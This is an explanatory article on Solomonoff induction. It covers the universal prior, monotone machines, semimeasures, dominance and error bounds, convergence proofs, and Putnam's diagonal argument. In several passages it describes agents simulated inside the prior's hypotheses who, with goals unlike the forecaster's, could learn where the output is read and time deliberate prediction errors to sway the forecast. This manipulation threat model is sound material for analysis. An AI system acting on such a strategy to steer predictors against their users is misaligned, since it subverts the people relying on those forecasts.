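# Solomonoff induction and the universal prior: how it predicts, why the choice of machine matters, and what it says about agents inside simulated worlds

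## Sequence prediction, programs and Turing machines

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and, before any data arrive, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones. This initial weighting is called the universal prior. As data come in, the method drops the programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next symbol from those that remain. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) developed the idea in the early 1960s. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so it serves as an ideal. Philosophers discuss it as an account of reasoning from evidence, and computer scientists prove theorems about it.

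### Guessing the next bit

The string 010101 does not determine its next bit, although nearly everyone would bet on 0. The same six bits begin the sequence 010101111…, in which every bit after the sixth is 1, and six tosses of a fair coin produce them with probability 1/64.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the general problem in terms of a predictor, a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit. No predictor can learn the pattern in every sequence. An opponent who knows the rule can always choose a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less, so the predictor keeps failing forever.

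Even without an opponent, past data fit too many patterns. A 2018 doctoral thesis by Sterkenburg gives the example of the string 010011000. It can be read as one zero and one one, two zeros and two ones, then three zeros, which makes the next bit 1. But if the block lengths are doubling (1, 2, 4), the next bit is a fourth zero. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued more generally that advice to extrapolate past regularities is empty unless it specifies which regularities. David Hume had earlier raised the deeper problem of why the past should be a guide to the future at all. Logic doesn't guarantee that it is, since the course of nature could change without contradiction. And arguing that extrapolation will keep working because it has worked so far assumes the very thing in question.

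Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that little is lost by representing the world as a string of bits, because questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven become sequence prediction once someone has encoded the observations so far. But the predictor only observes and never chooses an experiment, and the theory doesn't specify how to encode the observations.

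### Priors and conditioning

Bayesian reasoning is the standard way to weigh several rival patterns at once. A hypothesis here is a possible source of the data that assigns a probability to every finite string. The prior is the weight each hypothesis has before any data are seen. Conditioning on data means multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it assigned to those data, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior.

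Suppose there are just three hypotheses about the string above, with priors picked to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability it gives 010101 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits alternate for ever | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 94.6% |
| Fair coin | 0.64 | 1/64 | 0.01 | 2.7% |
| Alternate for six bits, then all ones | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.7% |

The coin hypothesis had the highest prior probability, but after six bits its posterior probability is low. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The first hypothesis predicts 0 with certainty, the coin gives it a probability of one half, and the third gives it none, so the weighted average is about 96%.

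If we swap the priors of the first and third hypotheses, the same six bits give a probability of about 4% for a 0. Both hypotheses predicted the data perfectly, so the data could not change the ratio between their probabilities, and the reasoner's preference between them comes entirely from the prior. The seventh bit will distinguish the two, but the same problem then arises with another rival (alternate for eight bits, then all ones).

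Bayesian reasoning therefore needs a prior that it cannot itself supply. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires that people's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and that they update by conditioning. The view does not specify which prior they should start with. Every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and in that sense no prior is universal. Solomonoff nevertheless proposed that one might be universal, or nearly so.

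There is a shortcut in the arithmetic that the rest of the theory relies on. Add up the products in the table and you get 0.37, the probability that the whole mixture of hypotheses gives to 010101. The same sum for 0101010 is 0.355. Divide the second by the first and out comes the forecast:

P(next bit is 0, given 010101) = P(0101010) / P(010101) ≈ 0.96

So a predictor needs only one thing, an assignment of probability to every finite string. Conditioning does the rest.

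### A machine with three kinds of tape

Solomonoff based his assignment of probabilities on computing machines. Alan Turing described the original model in 1936 as an idealised person who calculates with pen and paper, following instructions without any insight. The person is in one of finitely many states of mind and looks at one square of a paper tape at a time. Each instruction specifies what to do, and whether to change state, given the current state and the symbol on the square. A Turing machine has a mechanical head in place of the person.

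For prediction, it helps to give the machine separate tapes. It reads bits in order from an input tape, without going back. It can write, erase and reread freely on one or more work tapes. It also has a write-only output tape, where it cannot change a bit after writing it. In a machine of this type, called a monotone machine, more input can extend the output but never revise it.

A machine with only two instructions (in state A, write 0 and go to B; in state B, write 1 and go to A) outputs 010101… forever without reading its input. Another small machine reads each input bit and writes it twice, so that 011 becomes 001111. Producing the growing blocks 01 0011 000111… requires a work tape, because the machine has to keep track of the current block length, and a fixed list of states cannot store a number that grows without limit. The machine keeps the count on the work tape and outputs only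 the zeros and ones. The output rule is the part of a machine or program that decides which bits of its computation go to the output. It hardly matters in this example, but it matters a good deal when the work tape holds a simulation of an entire world and the output is a small stream of bits taken from somewhere inside it.

Turing also showed that one machine can simulate every other machine. Such a universal machine reads a prefix that encodes another machine, then runs that machine on the rest of the input. Suppose the prefix 1101 encodes the bit-doubler on some universal machine. Given the input 1101011, the universal machine writes 001111, just as the doubler does when given 011. Any general-purpose computer works in much the same way, with a program in place of the prefix. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to encode machines as prefixes,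 and Turing's construction doesn't single one out.

A sequence is computable if some Turing machine would write it out bit by bit, without end. The binary digits of π are computable, though they look patternless. We can define an uncomputable sequence by numbering all the programs of a universal machine and setting the *k*-th bit to 1 if program *k* eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Every bit has a definite value, but computing them all would require solving the halting problem, which Turing proved no machine can do.

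Most people who work on computation accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Rathmanner and Hutter invoke the thesis to say that the computable hypotheses cover essentially any natural environment one could conceive of. Sterkenburg rightly objects that the thesis is about what people and machines can calculate by rote, and that it is much bolder to claim that nature produces only computable sequences, or at least sequences whose probabilities are computable. Still, the class of computable hypotheses is enormous, since it contains every hypothesis that anyone could specify well enough to calculate its predictions.

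### Measuring simplicity in bits

Once a universal machine is fixed, the simplicity of an object can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine produce it. A million bits of 010101… have low complexity, because a short program can specify the alternating pattern and where to stop. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, meaning that no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the tosses verbatim. This is because there are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

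The complexity depends on the machine, but the difference is bounded. If universal machine A can imitate universal machine B after reading a certain prefix, then the shortest program on A is longer than the shortest program on B by at most the length of that prefix.

For a string as short as 010101, the weights the universal prior gives to rival continuations depend mostly on the quirks of the chosen machine. If the alternation runs for a million bits, the program for "alternate for ever" is no longer than before, but a program for "alternate up to here, then all ones" has to contain the switching point, which typically takes about twenty bits to write down. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so those twenty bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. This gives an answer of sorts to Goodman's question about which regularity to extrapolate. The universal prior extrapolates all of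 them, with weights that fall steeply as the description gets longer.

### Solomonoff, Levin and the hope of settling induction

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, where he got to know the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap was trying to use logic alone to define the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Solomonoff liked this goal but, as he wrote much later, disliked how heavily Carnap's probabilities depended on the language chosen to describe the world.

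In the summer of 1956, Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes his exchange there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy had suggested that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered prediction as an exception. McCarthy replied that if a machine produced the start of a sequence and then carried on, its continuation would surely be a reasonable extrapolation. That reply contained the initial idea for Solomonoff's theory, but the participants took it no further.

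In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff proposed giving a string the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest description has n bits. If every binary string counts as a description, these weights add up to infinity, because there are 2^n strings of length n and so each length contributes a total of 1. He fixed this with an arbitrary damping factor. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out four models of induction, one of which assigns prior probabilities to strings according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. Solomonoff said the paper contained few rigorous results.

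Around 1970 in Moscow, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the idea rigorous by defining it on monotone machines, which avoids the infinite sum. A string's probability is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string when its input is random bits. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin was trying to develop a framework for studying complexity and randomness rather than to repair Solomonoff's theory, and he found the informal parts of the 1964 paper hard to follow. Solomonoff welcomed the result, but in a long technical argument he objected that the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one, because a machine may stop writing.

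Kolmogorov had arrived at the complexity measure by 1965 while trying to define what makes a sequence random, and Gregory Chaitin also reached it independently. It became known as Kolmogorov complexity. For Solomonoff, the measure was only a by-product of his search for the prior.

In *Abstracts of Selected Publications* (1997), Solomonoff called his method "an ideal theoretical solution to the problem of inductive inference" and held that the only argument worth considering was whether it gives good probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is arguably solved. They see the method as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Ockham's preference for the simplest. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, makes the more cautious claim that Solomonoff partially resolved the problem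 of finding a valid prior. Solomonoff did so by showing that a single distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though nobody can compute that distribution. Sterkenburg doubts even the philosophical claim and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. None of these claims addresses Hume's problem in its original form, since they all depend on the assumption that the data come from some restricted kind of source.

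### Two places for agents

Solomonoff induction only turns a string into a forecast, and nothing described so far has goals. Agents, meaning beings or systems that choose actions to achieve goals, come into the subject in two separate ways.

An agent can use the universal prior to predict the results of each available action and pick the one with the best expected result. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal induction combined with optimal decision making, and Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that combines the two. Such an agent treats the programs as hypotheses about its surroundings and is not itself part of them.

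Agents may also exist inside the hypotheses. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including programs that compute the history of a whole world from simple physical laws and then output a few bits read from some location in it. If such a world runs long enough, it may come to contain living things, some of them capable of science and long-range planning. These simulated agents don't consult the prior on the forecaster's behalf, and they need not share the forecaster's interests. Their program's output depends on what happens at the location it reads, so simulated agents who worked out where that was could arrange for particular bits to appear there.

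## How the universal prior assigns weight to programs and strings

A program that simulates a whole world can sway a forecast only as far as its weight allows, and the weight comes from an imaginary experiment with a coin. Take a universal monotone machine U and toss a fair coin each time it reads an input bit, so that heads puts a 1 on the tape and tails a 0. Now and then the tosses will spell out a program that does something orderly. The universal prior M gives each string x the probability that U's output begins with x:

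M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p that make U's output begin with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

### Why a program of n bits gets weight 2^(−n)

A given n-bit program appears at the start of the tape only if n coin tosses in a row match its bits, which happens with probability 2^(−n). A ten-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program gets half that. The tossing itself gives shorter programs more weight, so no separate rule is needed.

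Counting only minimal programs prevents double counting. If U's output begins with x once it has read 10, it also begins with x on the inputs 100 and 101, because a monotone machine cannot erase what it has written. The 1/4 assigned to 10 already includes those inputs, since they are the two ways the tosses can continue after 10. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines a minimal program as the input to the left of the reading head when U writes the last bit of x. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1, and the infinite sum that troubled Solomonoff in 1960 does not arise. A minimal program doesn't have to stop, and the machine may go on reading and writing long after it has produced x.

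Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, justify the weights by indifference. With no evidence either way, they treat the two values of each new bit in a description as equally likely. In their example, a closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit separates vegetables (0) from fruit (1), and a second bit separates apples (10) from oranges (11), the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. With a three-letter alphabet and one letter for each object, all three would get 1/3. Indifference therefore determines the weights only once a code is chosen, which for the universal prior means choosing a universal machine.

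M(x) adds up the weights of all the minimal programs for x, of which there are infinitely many on a universal machine. The shortest one contributes the most, but its length doesn't determine M(x). Sterkenburg points out that 2^(−length of the shortest program) and M(x) don't agree up to a constant factor. The theory doesn't need shortest programs, and the online tutorial *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents it without them.

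A forecast takes one division. Write xb for the string x followed by the bit b. M(xb) is the chance that the output begins with x and then continues with b, so the probability of b given x is

P(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

This is the same shortcut as in the three-hypothesis example with 010101.

### A machine small enough to add up

On a real universal machine nobody can carry out the sum. A toy machine with four behaviours shows how it works, though it isn't universal, because no input makes it imitate any fifth machine:

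- the program 0 writes 000… for ever;
- the program 10 writes 0101… for ever;
- the program 110 writes 111… for ever;
- after reading 111, the machine copies the rest of its input to the output.

Every sequence of tosses starts with exactly one of these four codes. We calculate M(0) from the minimal programs whose output begins with 0. The programs 0 and 10 qualify. The copying code, 111, qualifies only if the next toss is a 0, so its minimal program is 1110, with weight 1/16. For the string 01, the minimal copying program is 11101, which has five bits, and for 010 it has six.

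| Code | Output | Share of M(0) | Share of M(01) | Share of M(010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000… | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 111… | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | rest of the input | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Total | | 13/16 | 9/32 | 17/64 |

Before any data, then, the toy machine gives a first bit of 0 a probability of 13/16. After a 0, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (9/32) / (13/16) = 9/26, or about 35%. The all-zeros program has the shortest code and is still in the running, so the forecast leans towards another 0. If a 1 arrives anyway, it eliminates that program. The probability of a 0 after 01 is (17/64) / (9/32) = 17/18, or about 94%. (With the codes 0 and 10 swapped, the first of these three figures would stay the same and the other two would change.)

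Because the toy machine isn't universal, it never learns to predict a sequence such as 00110011…, which a person would pick up within a dozen bits. The third bit eliminates the last of the pattern-writing programs, leaving only the copier, and from then on the toy machine gives every bit a probability of 1/2. A universal machine has some prefix that makes it write 00110011…, and the weight of that prefix stays fixed as the data grow, while the copier's contribution halves with each bit.

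Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, separates three things people might mean by a universal machine. The weakest is that, for every string, some input makes the machine output it. The toy machine meets this condition because of its copier. A stronger condition is that the machine's prior dominates the prior of every other machine, meaning that it never falls below some fixed fraction of the other's probability. The toy machine fails this condition because a dedicated machine assigns probability 1 to n bits of 00110011…, while the toy machine soon assigns only 2^(−n−3). The strongest condition, which the definition of M requires, is that the machine can imitate every other machine.

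### Where the lost probability goes

If we change one line of the toy machine so that 110 writes a single 1 and then stops, M(1) is still 3/16, with 1/8 from the program 110 and 1/16 from 1111. But only the copier can produce a second bit after the 1, so M(10) and M(11) are 1/32 each. Their sum is 1/16, which is less than M(1) by 1/8, the probability of tossing 110. After a 1, the forecasts are now 1/6 for a 0 and 1/6 for a 1, and the remaining 2/3 is the probability that the output ends there.

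A probability measure on sequences must satisfy M(x) = M(x0) + M(x1), since every sequence that continues past x has 0 or 1 as its next bit. A semimeasure only has to satisfy M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1), and it may give the empty string less than 1. Every universal prior is a semimeasure for which the inequality is strict for some x, because a universal machine can simulate machines that stop writing.

Nobody can reliably weed out such machines beforehand, because no algorithm determines which programs compute proper probability measures, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A machine that has written nothing for a trillion steps may be about to write its next bit, or it may never write again. A computer can still approach M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever it finds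 a new minimal program p that produces x. The running total never falls, but nobody can tell how far it still is from M(x). A function that a computer can approach in this way is called lower semicomputable.

The meaning of the missing probability is less clear, and Wyeth and Hutter describe two interpretations. In the first, the sequence may actually end, and the altered toy machine gives probability 1/8 to the data being a single 1 and nothing more. This interpretation is at least coherent, because they prove that every semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over both finite and infinite sequences. In the second, some hypotheses have failed to produce a forecast, and the missing probability represents ignorance. The probability of another 1 after the first could then be anything from 1/6 to 5/6, depending on how the missing 2/3 is divided.

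Solomonoff preferred to rescale the two forecasts so that they add up to one, which here gives 1/2 each. Wyeth and Hutter think redistributing the lost probability could improve predictions, but they see no canonical way to do it. Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability should be interpreted as the chance that the universe ends. If any observation can be encoded in the bits, the end of the data could be encoded there too, and then no probability would have to be lost. Sterkenburg sees the semimeasure mainly as a technical device that gives the theory a class of hypotheses large enough to contain its own universal mixture. That view seems safer, since the coin-tossing construction wasn't designed to estimate when sequences end.

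### The prior as a weighted average of machines

We can also read the toy machine's table as a random choice among four smaller machines. The first few tosses choose one of them, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the chosen machine receives all later tosses as input. Three ignore their input. The fourth copies the random bits to the output, so it behaves as a fair coin. M is then a Bayesian mixture of four hypotheses, with these probabilities as their priors. After the data 01, alternation has posterior probability 8/9 and the coin 1/9, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, as before.

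Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, do the same for any universal machine. Number all monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let cᵢ be the code word that makes U imitate Tᵢ. Every program that produces output on U consists of some cᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ. The weight of the whole program is the weight of the code word multiplied by the weight of the input, so the sum splits up:

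M(x) = the sum over all i of 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) · Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ's output begins with x when Tᵢ reads random bits. Dropping every term except the i-th gives M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) · Mᵢ(x). This property, called dominance, means that M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Tᵢ gives it.

So the random bits choose the machine and then supply it with noise. The noise lets a deterministic machine represent hypotheses about chance. To model a coin that shows 1 three times out of four, for example, a machine can read two input bits per toss, write 0 if both are 0, and write 1 otherwise. Levin's 1971 thesis, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), contains the general result that for any computable probabilities, some machine turns fair coin tosses into outputs with those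 probabilities.

Levin also proved a version for semimeasures. Apart from a technicality about the empty string, machines reading random bits generate exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) describes how to build a machine for a given semimeasure. The builder keeps computing better approximations to the semimeasure from below. When the approximation for a string rises, the builder assigns more unused inputs to that string until their total probability matches the approximation. These inputs come from those that already produce the same string without its last bit. In the limit, the total probability of the inputs assigned to each string equals the semimeasure's value for that string.

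### When the two forms define the same priors

Each universal machine has its own M. One can also define a universal mixture without machines, by listing all lower semicomputable semimeasures and giving each a positive weight, where the weights are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. Mathematicians had long known that any prior of one kind stays within a constant factor of any prior of the other kind. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the two definitions yield exactly the same set of priors, except on the empty string, to which the coin-tossing form always gives probability 1 and a mixture always gives less.

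The split sum above shows that every coin-tossing prior is a mixture. To show the converse, we turn a list of weights into code words. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, gets one code word of two bits and one of three. If a weight can only be approximated from below, we add code words each time the approximation rises. There is always room for them as long as the weights sum to at most 1.

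Sterkenburg noticed a gap in this half of the proof. Many different machines can generate the same semimeasure, so if one picks a machine for every semimeasure on the list, some machines may never be picked. The new machine might then be unable to imitate every machine, as a universal machine must. One can fix this by taking any universal machine V and picking it for the semimeasure it generates. The new machine can then imitate everything V can.

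A dominant semimeasure is not necessarily a universal prior in this sense. Wood and colleagues show that every universal prior must lose some probability at every string x. For every program that produces x, there is another that runs the first until it has written as many bits as x has, and then stops. The second program is longer only by a fixed number of bits plus a description of the length of x, so the loss is at least a fraction of M(x) determined by that extra length. But a dominant semimeasure can be altered so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. It remains dominant, with a different constant, but it loses no probability at the first step and so cannot be a universal mixture. Young explains that a machine that always begins by writing a bit can't imitate one that never writes anything.

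This probably doesn't matter for prediction. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the narrower set has any advantage, and they say the proofs that the forecasts converge use only dominance. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) doesn't make the distinction and takes M to be any dominant lower semicomputable semimeasure.

Sterkenburg proved that replacing the fair coin with another computable source of random bits leaves the set of priors produced by all universal machines unchanged. The source must give zero probability to every single infinite sequence and positive probability to every code word the machine uses. A coin that lands on 1 two times out of three qualifies. With that coin, the four-bit program 1111 has weight 16/81, about 0.20, while the three-bit program 000 has weight 1/27, about 0.04, so a longer program can outweigh a shorter one. Programs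 of equal length can also have very different weights. Yet the prior this coin produces on a given universal machine is identical to the prior a fair coin produces on some other universal machine.

Sterkenburg concludes that the two usual philosophical defences of the universal prior, indifference between inputs of equal length and Ockham's preference for short descriptions, depend on one way of writing it down. Short programs do get more weight once someone picks a machine and a fair coin, but the mathematics gives no reason to describe the prior that way rather than with a biased coin. The criticism is fair, but a weaker preference remains in every description. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1000 or above, so any universal mixture must give very little weight to nearly all of its infinitely many hypotheses. Those hypotheses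 need not be complicated in any sense a scientist would recognise.

The same universal mixture can be written with different weights on its hypotheses. Consider the hypothesis that the source tosses a coin once and then writes either all zeros or all ones. The probability it gives any string is the average of the probabilities given by two simpler hypotheses, one for each outcome, so some of its weight can be moved to those two in equal shares without changing the mixture's probability for any string. A universal mixture contains many such hypotheses, including every universal mixture. Hutter had argued for giving each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number on the list. These weights are optimal in the sense that no other permissible choice exceeds them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that every universal mixture can be rewritten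 with weights that have this property, so the property cannot single out a best mixture. Someone who can't decide between universal machines could average over all their priors, but Young proves that if the weights are lower semicomputable, the average is again the prior of some universal machine.

### A prior over machines by number of states

The mixture form allows machines to be weighted by the size of their instruction tables instead of by program length. If the number of tapes and the symbols are fixed, there are only finitely many instruction tables for machines with n states. The n-state machines can therefore share a total weight of, say, 2^(−n) equally, with each machine reading random bits. The result is a mixture over all monotone machines with positive, computable weights, so it is a universal prior, and by the theorem of Wood and colleagues some universal machine would produce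 it from coin tosses.

In this version, each line of the table covers one combination of the current state and the symbols under the heads. It specifies what to write on the work tapes, how the heads move and which state comes next. A separate entry specifies whether to write a 0, a 1 or nothing on the output tape. The machine cannot read its output tape, so these entries don't affect anything else it does.

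The smallest interesting case is a machine that switches between states A and B and ignores its input. In each state it can write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are nine possible machines, which differ only in their output rule. Writing 0 in state A and 1 in state B gives 0101…, and the reverse gives 1010…. Of the other seven machines, three give only zeros, three give only ones, and one gives no output. All nine have equal weight because they have the same number of states.

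An online exchange, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, considers a machine with ten states, one input tape, two work tapes and binary symbols. The three heads can read eight combinations of symbols, so the machine's table has 80 lines. The output entries can be filled in 3^80 ways, or about 1.5 × 10^38. If the work tapes hold a simulated world, machines that differ only in these entries all compute the same world, and the prior gives them equal weight. For each machine that writes a 1 in a certain situation, another writes a 0 there, so people dispute how much the inhabitants could infer about what their machine writes. One participant adds that none of these output rules would reproduce the recordings of a particular camera inside the world. Doing so would take many more states, and each added state lowers the machine's weight.

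## What is proved about its predictions, and why it cannot be computed

A prior built from instruction tables and one built from program lengths give different weights to almost every hypothesis. But both have the dominance property, and the main theorems about the universal prior's predictions assume little else.

### A fixed budget of errors

Dropping all but one term of a mixture gives the dominance inequality, as before:

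M(x) ≥ w · P(x)

This holds for every string x and every hypothesis P in the mixture, where w is the weight of P. Sunehag and Hutter call this property the key to the strong convergence results.

To get from there to a statement about forecasts, we need a way to score them. The usual choice is log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that actually arrives, it loses −log₂ p bits. Certainty about the right bit costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/4 costs two. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities given to its successive bits, so the losses along the string x add up to −log₂ M(x). Subtract the loss of P on the same string and apply dominance:

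loss of M − loss of P = log₂ (P(x) / M(x)) ≤ −log₂ w

The difference on the left is M's regret relative to P. It never exceeds −log₂ w, whatever the string's length or source. In the three-hypothesis example, the mixture gave 010101 a probability of 0.37, a loss of 1.43 bits. The alternating hypothesis had zero loss, so the regret was 1.43 bits. That hypothesis had a weight of 0.35, so the bound is 1.51 bits, and the regret would stay below it even if the alternation continued for a billion bits.

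If a program of weight 2^(−100) generates a deterministic sequence, it predicts that sequence perfectly, so all of M's loss is regret, and the total is at most 100 bits. M loses more than one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, so this can happen at most 100 times in the infinite sequence. Probabilities below one quarter occur at most 50 times, and probabilities below 99% occur fewer than 6,900 times.

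This can be shown more directly. When M gives the actual bit a probability below one half, most of the remaining weight is on programs that wrote the other bit or stopped writing. The new bit eliminates those programs, so the remaining weight at least halves. That weight starts at 1 and never falls below 2^(−100), because the right program always survives, so this can happen at most a hundred times.

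Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a version that counts small errors as well as large ones. The error at each step is one minus the probability M gave to the actual bit. Over the whole sequence, these errors sum to at most ln(1/w), or about 69 in this example.

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur, which matters if agents inside some of the programs can choose when to cause them.

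### Convergence to the true probabilities

If the data come from a coin that shows 1 three times out of four, even someone who knows this will often guess wrong. The relevant test is whether M's forecasts approach 3/4. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that they do, and that the same holds for every computable probability measure. The proof has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between M's forecast and the true one by taking the difference between the square roots of their probabilities for each possible bit, squaring it, and adding the results for the two bits.
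2. This distance is never larger than M's expected regret on that bit, with natural logarithms in place of base 2.
3. By dominance, the expected regrets over all bits add up to at most ln(1/w), so the expected distances do too.
4. If there were a positive probability that the forecasts stayed apart by some fixed amount infinitely often, the expected total distance would be infinite, which contradicts step 3.

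So the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 under the true measure. Decisions based on the forecasts also do well. If a predictor who knows the source makes E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes E plus a number of order √E (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*).

Standard statistical methods have a weaker guarantee. A statistician who estimates an unknown coin's bias needs roughly ½ log₂ n more bits over n tosses than someone who knows the bias. That is about ten extra bits for a million tosses, and the number keeps growing. If the bias is a computable number, M needs only a fixed number of extra bits. If it isn't, M does at most a constant worse than the statistician, because the statistician's method is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's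 Razor*, finds the constant bound less surprising than it looks, because there are only countably many computable sources. Each can have a positive weight, whereas the statistician has to spread the weight over a continuum of possible biases.

The theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1, so exceptions are possible. A fair coin could land heads forever, and M would then become nearly certain of heads instead of converging to one half.

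The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about the next bit. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n. This is because a program that writes n ones and then a 0 has to contain a description of n. For most n the probability is no more than about 1/n, but it jumps when n has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, M gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around that time. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but points out that people did prepare for software failures on 1 January 2000. Large jumps must be rare, since the probabilities for all n have a finite sum.

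The constant can also be too large to be useful. Hutter imagines a sequence in which every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The general bound allows about a million errors, although a person would expect a third copy after seeing two. A sharper theorem bounds the number of future errors by the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus a small term that depends on the number of observations. It allows only a few errors after the first picture.

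The source also has to be computable, and nobody knows whether nature is. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature doesn't share statisticians' computational limits. The regret bound is safer because it requires no assumption about the source. On any sequence, M does nearly as well as every computable predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's inductive logic. He argued that an ideal method of induction should eventually pick up any computable pattern, meaning that its probability for the next instance rises above one half and stays there. He also required the method to be computable, since otherwise it is hardly a method. He proved that no method can meet both demands.

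*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) gives a simple form of the proof. Take any computable predictor and construct a sequence as follows:

1. Compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 0.
2. If it is one half or less, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Give the predictor the bits written so far and return to step 1.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of one half or less, so it never learns the pattern. Yet the pattern is computable, because a program can generate it with only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. An opponent can defeat any predictor whose rule they know, as we saw at the start. Putnam added that a program can act as the opponent whenever the predictor is computable.

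We can try this on the toy machine with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. It gives a first 0 a probability of 13/16, so we write 1. After a 1, the probability of a 0 is 1/6, so we write 0. Only the copying code is now consistent with the sequence, so every later forecast is exactly one half, and we write 0 each time. The toy machine never learns to predict the resulting sequence, 1000…, even though the pattern is simple. A richer computable predictor would learn that sequence, but the same procedure would produce another one that it fails to predict.

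Leike and Hutter use the construction to prove that M isn't computable. If M were computable, the sequence built against it would be too, and the program for that sequence would have some weight w above zero. By dominance, M would give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least w. But M gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t bits together at most 2^(−t), which is less than w once t is large enough. M is uncomputable because it learns every computable sequence, and no other definition could keep that ability and be computable.

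Carnap was not persuaded that a method has to learn every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam thought scientists' existing methods could establish the law, and that any adequate account of those methods had to allow for this.

Putnam also believed that another method escaped the argument. As scientists propose hypotheses, this method always uses the earliest one proposed that the data haven't refuted. It will settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, objects that the method gets its hypotheses from outside. No program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else, so a supply of proposals that covered them all would be uncomputable.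 If Putnam's method may draw on such a supply, a Bayesian may give each hypothesis in the same supply a positive weight. This objection seems decisive. The conflict between the two demands affects every method of induction, not just Carnap's.

### Levin's wider class of hypotheses

One of Solomonoff's 1964 models was a mixture over all computable probability measures, and he noted that this mixture wasn't computable. Levin addressed this by admitting more hypotheses, including machines that stop producing output.

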